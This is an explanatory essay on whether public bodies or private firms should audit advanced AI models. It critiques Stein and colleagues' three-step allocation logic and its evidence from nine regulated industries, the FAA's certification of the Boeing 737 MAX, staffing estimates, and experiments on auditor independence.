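# Public or private auditors for advanced AI: the three-step logic of Stein and colleagues

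## The question of who should audit AI, and the three-step answer

An AI audit is an outside examination of a company that develops artificial intelligence, or of the models it builds. Auditors may test what a model can do, inspect the company's defences against intruders, read its risk-management files or monitor a model after release. In older industries such as aviation and accounting, governments decided long ago which auditing jobs to do themselves and which to leave to private firms. For advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, the question was still open in 2024. The United Kingdom had set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and the United States had one inside its standards agency. Governments elsewhere also had to choose whether to audit the models themselves, support private auditors, or do both.

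*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in other industries and draws from them a three-step procedure that governments can use to decide who should audit AI. It concludes that public bodies, meaning government institutions that audit or oversee auditors, should take direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, and may need hundreds of staff for this. Private auditors under public oversight could handle much of the rest.

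### Stages, scopes and access

An audit has three stages, and different people can carry out each: designing the audit's methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging that evidence and reporting on it. Stein and colleagues illustrate this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that a computer can score. Developing the benchmark means choosing or writing questions that suit its purpose, such as testing for biological risk, and packaging them as software. Collecting the evidence means running the model through the questions, which can take substantial engineering effort because the data and tools have to work with that model. The judge then reads the scores, decides whether the model needs further tests or corrections, and writes the report.

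Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit covers the developer's management processes, mostly through documents: how the company identifies risks, who is responsible for what, and where its data comes from. A security audit covers the developer's protection against unauthorized access to its software and data. A model audit covers the AI model itself, using several kinds of tests. Benchmarks are among the cheapest. In adversarial tests, people try to make the model produce something its developer does not want, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Systemic impact evaluations examine what happens when people use the model.

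Model audits depend a good deal on how much of the model the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, as an ordinary user would. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and gray-box access lies somewhere between. The more probing adversarial tests need gray- or white-box access, or extensive extra tooling around the model, because plain questioning can miss abilities that a determined person could draw out.

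### Four types of auditor

Stein and colleagues sort auditors into four types and compare them on independence, resources, competence and access to evidence.

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Does not depend on the firm for selection or pay; faces public scrutiny | Slow to expand or redirect | Can build it where the public cares about the risk; short of niche skills | Legal mandates and security clearances |
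| Publicly appointed auditor (private or non-profit, chosen by a public body) | Wins repeat work through quality | Tendering causes delay | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
| Auditee-selected auditor (chosen, and usually paid, by the firm under audit) | Has reason to be lenient, to win repeat work | Flexible; a market can grow with demand | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
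| Internal auditor (staff of the audited firm) | Shares the firm's interests | Directly available | Knows the product best; weaker on effects outside the firm | Usually the fullest |

These are ideal types. A civil servant may hope for a job at the company she inspects, and politicians may pressure a public body. Publicly appointed auditors often have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting to the firm they audit, so their high rating for independence reflects how independent they could be.

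The two middle rows could describe the same company working for different clients. Its specialists and its need for clearance would be the same, but its incentive and how soon it can start work would depend on who hired it.

### The theory underneath

Stein and colleagues borrow a theory from economics to get from this comparison to a recommendation. *The Economics of Hybrid Organizations* (Ménard, 2004) analysed arrangements, such as joint ventures and alliances, that fall between markets (buying something from a stranger) and hierarchies (ordering an employee to make it). The approach rests on transaction costs, the costs of making a deal and ensuring the other side keeps it. According to the later chapter *Hybrid Modes of Organization*, hybrids have multiplied because people see them as an efficient way to handle knowledge-based work and reduce the hazards of contracts.

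Stein and colleagues translate three of the theory's variables into auditing terms:

- Uncertainty becomes uncertainty about the risks of the technology.
- Transaction costs become the potential harm to third parties (the reason to audit at all), together with the cost of verifying the developer's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved (the reasons auditing is hard).
- Asset specificity, or how far an investment is tied to one use, becomes the rarity of the skills an auditor needs.

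Stein and colleagues add public concern about the risk, and the size and concentration of the market, because the economic theory largely leaves out power. All of these are conditions of the industry or of the particular audit. Their central claim is that an audit regime works when the auditor's characteristics match those conditions.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption. They did not measure whether any of the nine regimes is effective, and they do not claim to have established cause. Their cases can show that public bodies do more of the auditing under certain conditions, but the conclusion that they *should* do so depends on the matching assumption.

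That step is harder to defend for regulators than for firms, because companies in a badly designed joint venture lose money and can leave, while a badly designed audit regime can last for decades if no disaster exposes it. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that politics also shaped the regimes they studied, as did the chance of which government department had the experts.

### The three steps

In the first step, the policymaker asks whether the audit is critical. Criticality combines potential harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, cost of verification and sensitivity of information. When it is high, accuracy matters more than speed or cost, and the audit needs an independent auditor, either a public body or one that a public body appoints. Stein and colleagues would let the firm choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the testing procedure is standardised.

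The second step, **efficiency**, is to determine who has the capacity, competence and access to do the audits, or can efficiently build them. This depends on how rare the necessary skills are and how many audits are needed. A public body could never test every new radio device on the market, but it might be able to audit a handful of AI developers. Private parties can do the work when the volume of audits is high and the auditor needs no sensitive information.

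**Step 3: suitable auditors.** By now the policymaker knows which characteristics the audit most demands, and picks the type of auditor that has them.

Safety comes before efficiency, so a cheap and quick auditor who lacks independence is ineligible for a critical audit.

One example is a white-box test of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The potential harm is catastrophic, and nobody can estimate the risk with confidence. Verification is expensive because biologists and machine-learning engineers have to work by hand with methods that nobody has standardised. The information is extremely sensitive because a successful test describes how to misuse the model. The audit is critical, which rules out internal auditors and auditors chosen by the auditee.

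The skills needed are rare, which counts against a public body on efficiency, but the volume of audits is low. Stein and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical industry of six developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. Its Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, is 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, and they count anything above 1,000 as highly concentrated. With so few firms, and with training costs that keep others out, a public body's slowness is tolerable. It can also obtain clearances and appoint the experts it lacks. The suitable auditor is therefore a public body working with publicly appointed specialists. Stein and colleagues imagine a joint team that also includes senior people from the developer, who know the model.

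A black-box benchmark such as MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across 57 tasks, from mathematics to law. A program puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. The audit is not critical, because the procedure is standardised and easy to verify, and the auditor learns nothing that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. On efficiency, many machine-learning engineers could run the audit, demand could grow with every new model, and competition might produce better benchmarks. A private auditor chosen by the auditee is therefore sufficient, provided that a public body accredits such auditors and sets quality standards with consequences for failure.

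The two cases differed mostly in verification cost and information sensitivity, which depend on the particular audit. Potential harm and uncertainty are largely properties of the AI industry, and both tests could be run on the same model. Benchmarks therefore received a low rating because they are easy to check and safe to share, and the rating does not imply that the model is safe.

### The recommended allocation, and where it is weak

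Under the three-step logic, public bodies and publicly appointed experts should run model tests that concern critical risks, such as those to national security, require white- or gray-box access, and involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight should conduct governance audits, most security audits, and black-box tests such as benchmarks. All types of auditor may help develop audits, and the AI developer may help collect evidence in every case.

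One heading in the paper refers to public involvement in "Gray- and Black-Box Model Evaluations", but the abstract and the text below the heading say white- or gray-box. The heading is evidently a mistake, and it remained in the conference version of October 2024. A reader who relied on it would assign public bodies the benchmarks that the paper leaves to the market. In August 2025, Stein and colleagues retitled the arXiv preprint *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations – AISIs?* (an AISI is an AI safety institute) and changed "audit" to "evaluation" in much of the abstract. The abstract's recommendations stayed the same.

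The treatment of security audits is less convincing than the rest. When assessing the cost of verification, Stein and colleagues describe these audits as unstandardised, requiring significant expertise and involving sensitive information. When recommending an auditor, they call them more standardised and relatively mature, and assign them to the private market with an exception for "certain kinds". Both descriptions may be right, for different security audits. Checking that a company follows an established information-security standard is routine in many industries, while probing whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model is not. Stein and colleagues do not explain how to separate the two kinds, although by their own first step that distinction determines who audits.

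Tests that combine a grave risk with shallow access cause a similar problem. Suppose biologists question a model for a month through its ordinary interface to see whether it would help with a dangerous pathogen. The risk is the same as in the white-box test above. In a worksheet on resources, Stein and colleagues list the access needed for this kind of expert testing as black- or gray-box, with a question mark. A purely black-box test would fail the access condition, so a literal reading would leave it to the private market, although the criticality step would hardly allow that.

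Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, come closer to dealing with such cases, though only for the stage of developing a test. (Stein, Trager and Oueslati worked on both papers, so this is a refinement and not an outside check.) They first ask which actors are capable of developing a given test, then which of those are suitable, considering speed, independence and whether a public body could tell if the test did not work. They reach different answers for two tests of the same biological threat:

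- For a white-box test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, developers of the test may need classified information and extensive access. Public bodies should build it in-house.
- For a study of how far a model helps people with information that is not classified, the developers need biologists more than clearances. Public bodies should fund several third parties, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests of their own that outsiders can verify.

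Thurnherr and colleagues warn that the stages can be hard to separate. If drawing out a dangerous ability takes repeated trial and error on a particular model, whoever develops the test needs the same access as whoever runs it.

### The rival design: regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, a problem they call the technical deficit. Leaving the details to industry standards bodies creates a democratic deficit, since unelected engineers end up making political choices. To fix both, Hadfield and Clark propose that government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators who can show that their methods achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose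 which one and switch later. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier paper by the pair, had already made the case for using this approach for AI and distinguished it from self-regulation on the ground that government, rather than the regulated company, determines the outcomes.

In the later journal version, Hadfield and Clark work through the same threat as in the example above. In their scenario, the government announces a date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group judges licence applicants against a broad principle: an applicant's work should give high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks on the model would not make non-state groups better at producing bioterror agents. The experts refine the principle, perhaps into numerical measures, as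 they learn more.

Under the three-step logic, testing whether a model helps with biological weapons is the clearest case for a public or publicly appointed auditor. In a regulatory market, the company being audited instead chooses the auditor who runs that test, and the public body judges the auditor.

Hadfield and Clark make a serious argument for private regulators. Testing methods have to improve as fast as the models do, and they doubt that public employees would ever have the incentives or backing to invent them. "This is just not what the public sector is good at," they write. They add that a private regulator could hold licences in many countries at once, each with its own required outcomes. Stein and colleagues analyse only a single jurisdiction, but a developer with customers in thirty countries would not want to deal with a separate public auditor in each.

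Stein and colleagues could reply that private experts still do much of the inventing in their scheme, since every type of auditor may help develop tests and a public body can appoint outside specialists to run them. Duplication across borders is a real drawback, but Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the institutes of countries that host frontier developers could avoid it by developing and running the most critical tests for the others.

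The small number of developers is a bigger problem for the market design. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition between regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must risk losing them. A global market helps somewhat, but the concentration that makes direct public auditing practical in the three-step logic also leaves private regulators with too few clients to compete for.

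A government can count car crashes and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients' cars crash too often, but it can't wait for a count of biological attacks. To find out whether a red-teaming company did its job, the expert group would have to repeat some of its tests, with comparable skill and access to the model. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical experts. They could fairly add that checking a sample takes fewer people than running every test, and that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing a thousand companies. But when there are only six companies, overseeing regulators instead saves much less work.

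The two sides hold similar views on less critical audits. Accredited private firms that compete to do governance audits under public standards look much like a regulatory market, and Hadfield and Clark do not recommend their model for every setting. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, written with Freedman, Hadfield accepts that some tasks belong to government alone.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether companies should choose who oversees them. In the market design, companies compare regulators on cost and efficiency, while the licence is supposed to guarantee quality, which works only if the threat to revoke it is credible. Hadfield and Clark themselves name the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX as cases where government oversight of such intermediaries failed. They conclude that governments must pay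 for proper oversight, and they expect rival regulators to expose one another's cheating. Stein and colleagues would rather remove the auditor's incentive to please the company, at least for critical audits, and they cite experimental evidence that auditors are more truthful when the firm does not pick and pay them. A third remedy, compulsory liability insurance, appears in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The insurer that assesses a developer's risk could lose its own capital if it underestimated that risk.

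## What nine regulated industries show

The evidence for the three steps comes from nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. Stein and colleagues began with sectors that governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom class as critical infrastructure. They kept those with especially fast innovation, judged by patents, and picked a typical product or security system in each. The American regimes cover civil aircraft certification, medical software approval, securities ratings, audits of public companies' accounts, radio device authorisation, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. They added the EU's oversight of large online platforms, which has less of an American counterpart.

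Stein and colleagues identified the auditors in each industry by asking Google and ChatGPT, keeping the bodies that both named, and confirming each body's role from its website, federal law or press reports. All nine industries already have a formal regime, so the sample includes none without one for comparison. The cases also overlap. Three concern cybersecurity, and the entries for defence contractors and power grids use the same salary figures and the same family of technical standards.

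### From nuclear plants to radio devices

Nuclear cybersecurity is the clearest case of public auditing. The regulator judges whether a plant's systems are secure and collects the evidence with the plant's staff. Aviation looks similar on paper, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes part in writing the rules, collecting evidence and reaching the verdict.

Private auditors collect and judge the evidence on radio devices, while public bodies set the rules and check the auditors. Stein and colleagues explain this by the number and variety of devices, the relatively low harm a faulty one can do, and auditors' ability to verify a device without extensive trials.

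The regulators' workforces differ in the same way. Stein and colleagues reproduce figures from Van Loo (2019) comparing the numbers of monitors and lawyers at American regulators. Monitors make up more than 90% of the two groups combined at the nuclear, aviation and drug regulators, but 34% at the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees radio devices.

### How the scoring works

Stein and colleagues compare the industries on seven factors. They could not measure most of these directly, so they chose a stand-in for each:

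- **Potential harm:** the impact and likelihood of a related accident in the UK's National Risk Register.
- **Uncertainty about risk:** the length of the relevant international standards, and the share still under development.
- **Verification cost:** how invasive the test procedure is, from a check on paper to experiments in real use.
- **Sensitivity of information:** the strictest government classification that applies to the product.
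- **Market concentration:** the Herfindahl index.
- **Rarity of skills:** the salary for a comparable private-sector job.
- **Public concern:** the number of Google News results from 2019 to 2024.

They then rate each factor low, medium or high, scored as 1, 2 or 3. Nuclear cybersecurity gets a 3 for harm because the risk register classes a civil nuclear accident as catastrophic. It gets a 2 for uncertainty because the standards run to more than 2,000 pages but fewer than half are still in development. It also gets a 2 for verification cost, based on inspections and simulations, and a 3 for sensitivity, because the information is "restricted". The remaining ratings are 3 for concentration, based on an index of 1,500, 2 for skills, based on a $122,000 salary, and 3 for public concern, based on 43 million news results. The total is 18, or 2.57 per factor. Stein and colleagues print 2.66 because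 they left one of the medium ratings out of their tally.

Their main finding concerns only five of the factors: the four that make up criticality, and market concentration. They plot the industries by rank and print no average for these five, so the averages below are recalculated from the individual ratings in their appendix. The second average is calculated after changing five ratings that conflict with the paper's own cut-offs.

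| Industry | Harm | Uncertainty | Verification cost | Sensitivity | Concentration | Average | Average with cut-offs applied | Stages with a public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | All three |
| Aircraft | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | All three |
| Medical software | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | All three |
| Online platforms (EU) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | All three |
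| Defence contractors | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Two |
| Power grids | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Developing rules only |
| Radio devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Developing rules only |
| Securities ratings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Developing rules only |
| Company accounts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Developing rules only |

The original ratings fit the thesis well at the extremes. The two industries with the highest scores have public bodies at every stage, and in the three with the lowest scores public bodies only help develop the rules. But the four industries that tie at 2.0 cover nearly the whole range of public involvement, so a policymaker could not tell from that score alone whether a regulator does everything or only helps develop the rules.

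### Ratings that do not follow the cut-offs

The middle of the table also depends on some doubtful ratings. For medical software, Stein and colleagues use the risk register's entry for an accident with dangerous goods, which is an odd stand-in for faulty software. For online platforms, they use the entry for public disorder. Both entries have a limited impact and a likelihood of 1–5%, so both industries should be rated low, but Stein and colleagues rate medical software high.

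Some concentration ratings also don't match the index values. An index below 500 should count as low, but defence contractors are rated high at 176 and power grids medium at 211. Radio devices, at 557, should be medium but are rated low. They are also rated low on uncertainty, although their standards run to about 5,000 pages, which is too long for that rating.

With the cut-offs applied, nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft still score highest and company accounts lowest. Radio devices rise to 2.0 and medical software falls to 1.6, although medical software has far more public involvement. Stein and colleagues rate radio devices' information as highly sensitive in the appendix, for the same reason as aircraft electronics, but describe it as less sensitive in the main text. A low rating would bring radio devices down to 1.6, level with medical software. The contrast between the extremes remains,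 but there is little sign of a steady relationship between score and public involvement among the industries in between.

Some of the figures measure the wrong thing, but this doesn't change the result. For example, aviation's concentration index of 1,030, just above the line for a high rating, is for airlines, while the audit is of aircraft. Aircraft manufacturing is probably more concentrated, so the rating would still be high. Stein and colleagues have no measured figure for online platforms. They assume six firms with the same market shares as in their hypothetical AI industry, and warn that this is inaccurate.

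The news counts seem to depend heavily on the search phrase. "Cyber security nuclear plant" returned 43 million results and "cybersecurity power grid" returned 50,000, but the public is unlikely to care 860 times as much about cybersecurity at nuclear plants as in the power grid. The count for AI was 6.5 million, which is medium by the cut-offs, though the main text describes public concern about AI as high.

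Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are somewhat arbitrary and depend on the cases they selected, and they are unsure where AI belongs. AI's average over all seven factors could be anywhere from 1.7, below defence contractors, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. The nine cases therefore can't establish that AI audits are critical, and that judgement has to come from evidence about AI.

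### Who certifies American aircraft

Aviation is one of the two industries that best support the thesis, so it matters how much of the auditing the FAA does itself. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *FAA Needs to Strengthen the Management of Its Designee Programs* (2004) that the FAA delegated the "vast majority" of its safety certification activities to about 13,600 outside people and organisations, known as designees. Guzzetti (2011), an official in the Department of Transportation's inspector general's office, said designees did about 90% of the regulatory compliance work at one aircraft manufacturer. A later trade-press article, AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, cites a GAO figure of more than 90% for new aircraft and parts.

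Many of these designees work for the manufacturer. Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, a company such as Boeing runs a unit of its own employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. These employees are internal auditors, the least independent type, in the classification used by Stein and colleagues. Their ranking accounts for some outside involvement in aviation, which is one reason they place it behind nuclear cybersecurity. But ranking industries by who does most of the work, rather than by who takes part, would probably put aviation much lower.

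The FAA was meant to delegate the review of well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved in critical or novel ones, which is close to what the three-step logic recommends. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that pushed the nose down. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have attracted more scrutiny from the FAA.

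The company under audit helped decide how critical the audit was. Under the three-step logic, the policymaker makes that decision, but a policymaker who depends on the developer for the facts could make the same mistake.

The committee's investigators also found that Boeing's designees could not act independently of the company. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The concerns never reached the FAA. In several other cases, designees withheld important safety information from the FAA because no rule required them to share it. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

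The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and their verdict that delegation was "excessive" is partly a political judgement. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) reached a narrower but almost as worrying conclusion in 2021. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing's unit was also not structured to ensure that its staff were independent enough. World of Aviation, a trade publication, reported from the same audit that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees.

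The problems persisted. DOT OIG (2024) found that FAA managers had started a request to expand the unit's functions without knowing about open investigations into undue pressure there.

A public auditor can also give in to a powerful company, so having the FAA do the work itself would not necessarily have solved the problem. According to the House Transportation Committee, senior FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on two other safety questions, about rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. This may be more likely in a concentrated industry, because the regulator deals with the same few firms for decades. Stein and colleagues treat concentration mainly as a reason why public auditing is practical, and leave regulatory capture to future research.

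Some recent evidence also favours delegation. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates that individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft need before they can fly. The FAA reported that the two made comparable findings on production quality over eight months (FAA 2026), and it returned the task to Boeing in July 2026. The alternating weeks make this an unusually direct comparison between an internal and a public auditor. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and the task is a final check on aircraft whose design the FAA has already approved. The MCAS failure occurred at an earlier stage, the certification of a new design, for which nobody had a settled procedure.

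### How many auditors a government would need

Stein and colleagues also use the industry cases to estimate how many staff a public body would need to audit AI. They divide the number of public audit staff in an industry by its revenue, then multiply the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Revenue used ($ billion) | Staff per $ billion | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
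|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 0.36 | 66.67 as printed; 100 by division | 1,667 or 2,500 |
| Aircraft | 1,822 | 63 | 28.92 | 723 |
| Power grids | 11 | 0.81 | 13.58 | 340 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 184.61 | 6.54 | 164 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 33.54 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | 160.8 | 0.19 | 5 |

If AI belongs with the critical, concentrated industries, the relevant comparisons are nuclear cybersecurity, aircraft and medical devices. The claim that a country like the United States may need hundreds of public auditors is based on these three.

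The nuclear figure should carry little weight. The printed rate does not match the numbers behind it, since 36 staff divided by $0.36 billion is 100 staff per $1 billion. Only 12 of the 36 support the cybersecurity programme, while the rest work on plant workers' fitness for duty and on mock attacks. The bigger problem is that the $0.36 billion in revenue is an estimate of the American market for nuclear-plant cybersecurity, a tiny part of what the nuclear industry earns. The equivalent for AI would be the amount developers spend on security, not the industry's whole revenue. The power-grid figure has the same problem.

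The aviation figure mixes two kinds of work. Of the 1,822 staff, only 452 come from the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, which handles the audits in this case study. The other 1,370 come from Flight Standards, which has a much wider remit. With certification staff alone, the rate falls to about 7.2 per billion dollars and the estimate for AI to about 180 staff, close to the figure from medical devices. (The radio rate is too low because Stein and colleagues divided American staff by worldwide revenue. American revenue alone would give about 0.8 per billion, or 21 staff.) The better comparisons therefore suggest an AI audit staff in the low hundreds.

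Even these rates show only what governments paid for, which may be less than the work required. The FAA's numbers leave out the manufacturers' employees who do most of the certification. In *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), the inspector general found that the agency had no comprehensive process for determining how many people it needed to oversee those employees.

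The method works less well when AI revenue changes quickly. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its November 2 securities filing. At that pace, its annual revenue would be $68 billion. That figure is worldwide and the original $25 billion was for the US alone, so the two are not strictly comparable. With $68 billion in revenue, the formula would give 445 public staff at the medical-device rate, about 1,970 at the aviation rate and more than 4,500 at the printed nuclear rate, before counting any other developer.

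A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, so the formula would have multiplied the staff needed to audit the company by twelve in a year. The work is unlikely to have grown that much. Revenue rises when more customers use a model, but testing whether the model helps with a biological weapon takes about as long with a billion users as with a million. A price war could also halve revenue, and with it the recommended staff, while the models became more dangerous. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry does not necessarily track the demand for audits. Given the 2026 figures, that is a reason to drop the formula, at least for model tests.

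Their second method estimates staffing from the audit tasks themselves. They sent AI auditing experts a worksheet on the staff needed to audit one model or one significant update. They received 11 responses: three from AI companies, three from regulators' teams, two from academics and three from non-profit auditors. Benchmarks would take one to three people for a week. Four kinds of test are more demanding: expert adversarial testing, attempts to draw out hidden abilities, studies of how people interact with the model, and studies of its wider effects. The estimate for each is 10 to 100 people for a month, looking one to three years ahead and assuming high criticality. Judging the results would take another 3 to 20 people for a month.

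The four demanding tests and the judging together take between 43 and 420 person-months per model. If six developers each released two such models a year, the work would require 43 to 420 full-time staff, provided that it could be spread evenly over the year. That range is too wide to plan a budget with, and 11 experts is a small sample, but its upper end reaches the hundreds without relying on revenue. The number of staff depends on how many models need a full audit and how many of the four tests the public body has to run itself.

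## Experiments and statistics on who chooses and pays the auditor

The nine industries show where governments do their own auditing, but not whether independent auditors do better work than auditors chosen by the firm. Step 1 depends on the claim that they do, since it bars firm-chosen auditors from critical audits. Stein and colleagues rely on earlier research for this claim, and the strongest study they cite is about factories in western India.

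### When the factory no longer picks its auditor

The High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for the state's dirtier plants in 1996, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimneys, and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. These rules were strict, but in practice there was very little oversight. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

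Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
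- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants under the old rules, which allowed a direct comparison of the two groups.

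Under the old rules, auditors made up readings. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the repeat measurements were above it. The invented readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
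|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 in the second year), and the same firm reported higher pollution when the plant had not hired it, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the change. This is good evidence for Stein and colleagues' distinction between auditee-selected and publicly appointed auditors.

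The effect on pollution was smaller and less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

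The reductions came from the worst polluters, which fits how the regulator punished violations. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed, but two findings are suggestive. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, though the timing wasn't randomised. There is also tentative evidence that auditors hired by the plants became more accurate after a recent repeat measurement at one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes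 depend on one another, because an assigned auditor will still skip laboratory work that the fee doesn't cover, and occasional checks do little while a reputation for leniency brings in customers. The 80% is therefore the combined effect of independence, adequate pay and repeat measurements, and the effect of independence alone could be much smaller.

### Better ratings for better customers

Non-experimental evidence from finance more closely isolates the incentive to please a repeat customer. In structured debt, a bank bundles loans such as mortgages and sells claims on them in slices with different levels of risk. As the issuer, the bank pays an agency to rate the slices.

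Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, examined 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, or 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency that rated it. For each pair, they added up the structured debt from the same issuer that the agency rated in the twelve months around the deal. They converted each slice's letter grade into the interest premium that investors typically demanded for that grade, then averaged the premiums over the deal, so a lower number means a better rating. Because issuers divide their business unevenly among Moody's, S&P and Fitch, Efing and Hau could compare how different agencies treated the same issuer. They controlled for late payments on the loans, guarantees and other signs of risk.

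Efing and Hau found that credit rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. An increase of one standard deviation in shared business was associated with a 41% lower premium implied by the ratings, though that figure treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage, and the exact conversion is about a third. The favourable treatment was greater for deals with many slices, which are expensive to assess and make leniency harder for outsiders to detect. It was also greater in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, when defaults were rare and an inflated rating was less likely to embarrass the agency.

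The causation could also run the other way, with issuers sending more business to whichever agency already rated their deals highly. That would still be a reason not to let issuers choose, even though the agency would not have changed its judgement to please them. The comparison also shows only that large customers got better ratings than small ones, and small customers may have received inflated ratings too.

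Efing and Hau quote a US Justice Department complaint against S&P about a 2004 memorandum. It said that managers responsible for commercial relationships with clients took part in discussing the rating criteria. If the complaint is right, commercial pressure could have affected the criteria as well as the ratings. This is a reason to be cautious about Stein and colleagues' proposal to let every type of auditor help develop AI audits.

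### Independent auditors need not be public employees

In the Gujarat experiment, private firms did the audits under both sets of rules, and engineering colleges rather than government staff checked their work. The experiment compared auditors chosen by the plant with auditors appointed from outside. It therefore supports making auditors independent of the firms they audit, but it is not evidence that the state should employ the auditors.

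A second experiment in Gujarat, run alongside the first, concerned government staff. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of inspection at a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants' compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 working-paper version, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for a violation. But the regulator was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

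The extra visits mostly went to the wrong plants. When free to choose, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator targeted itself reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

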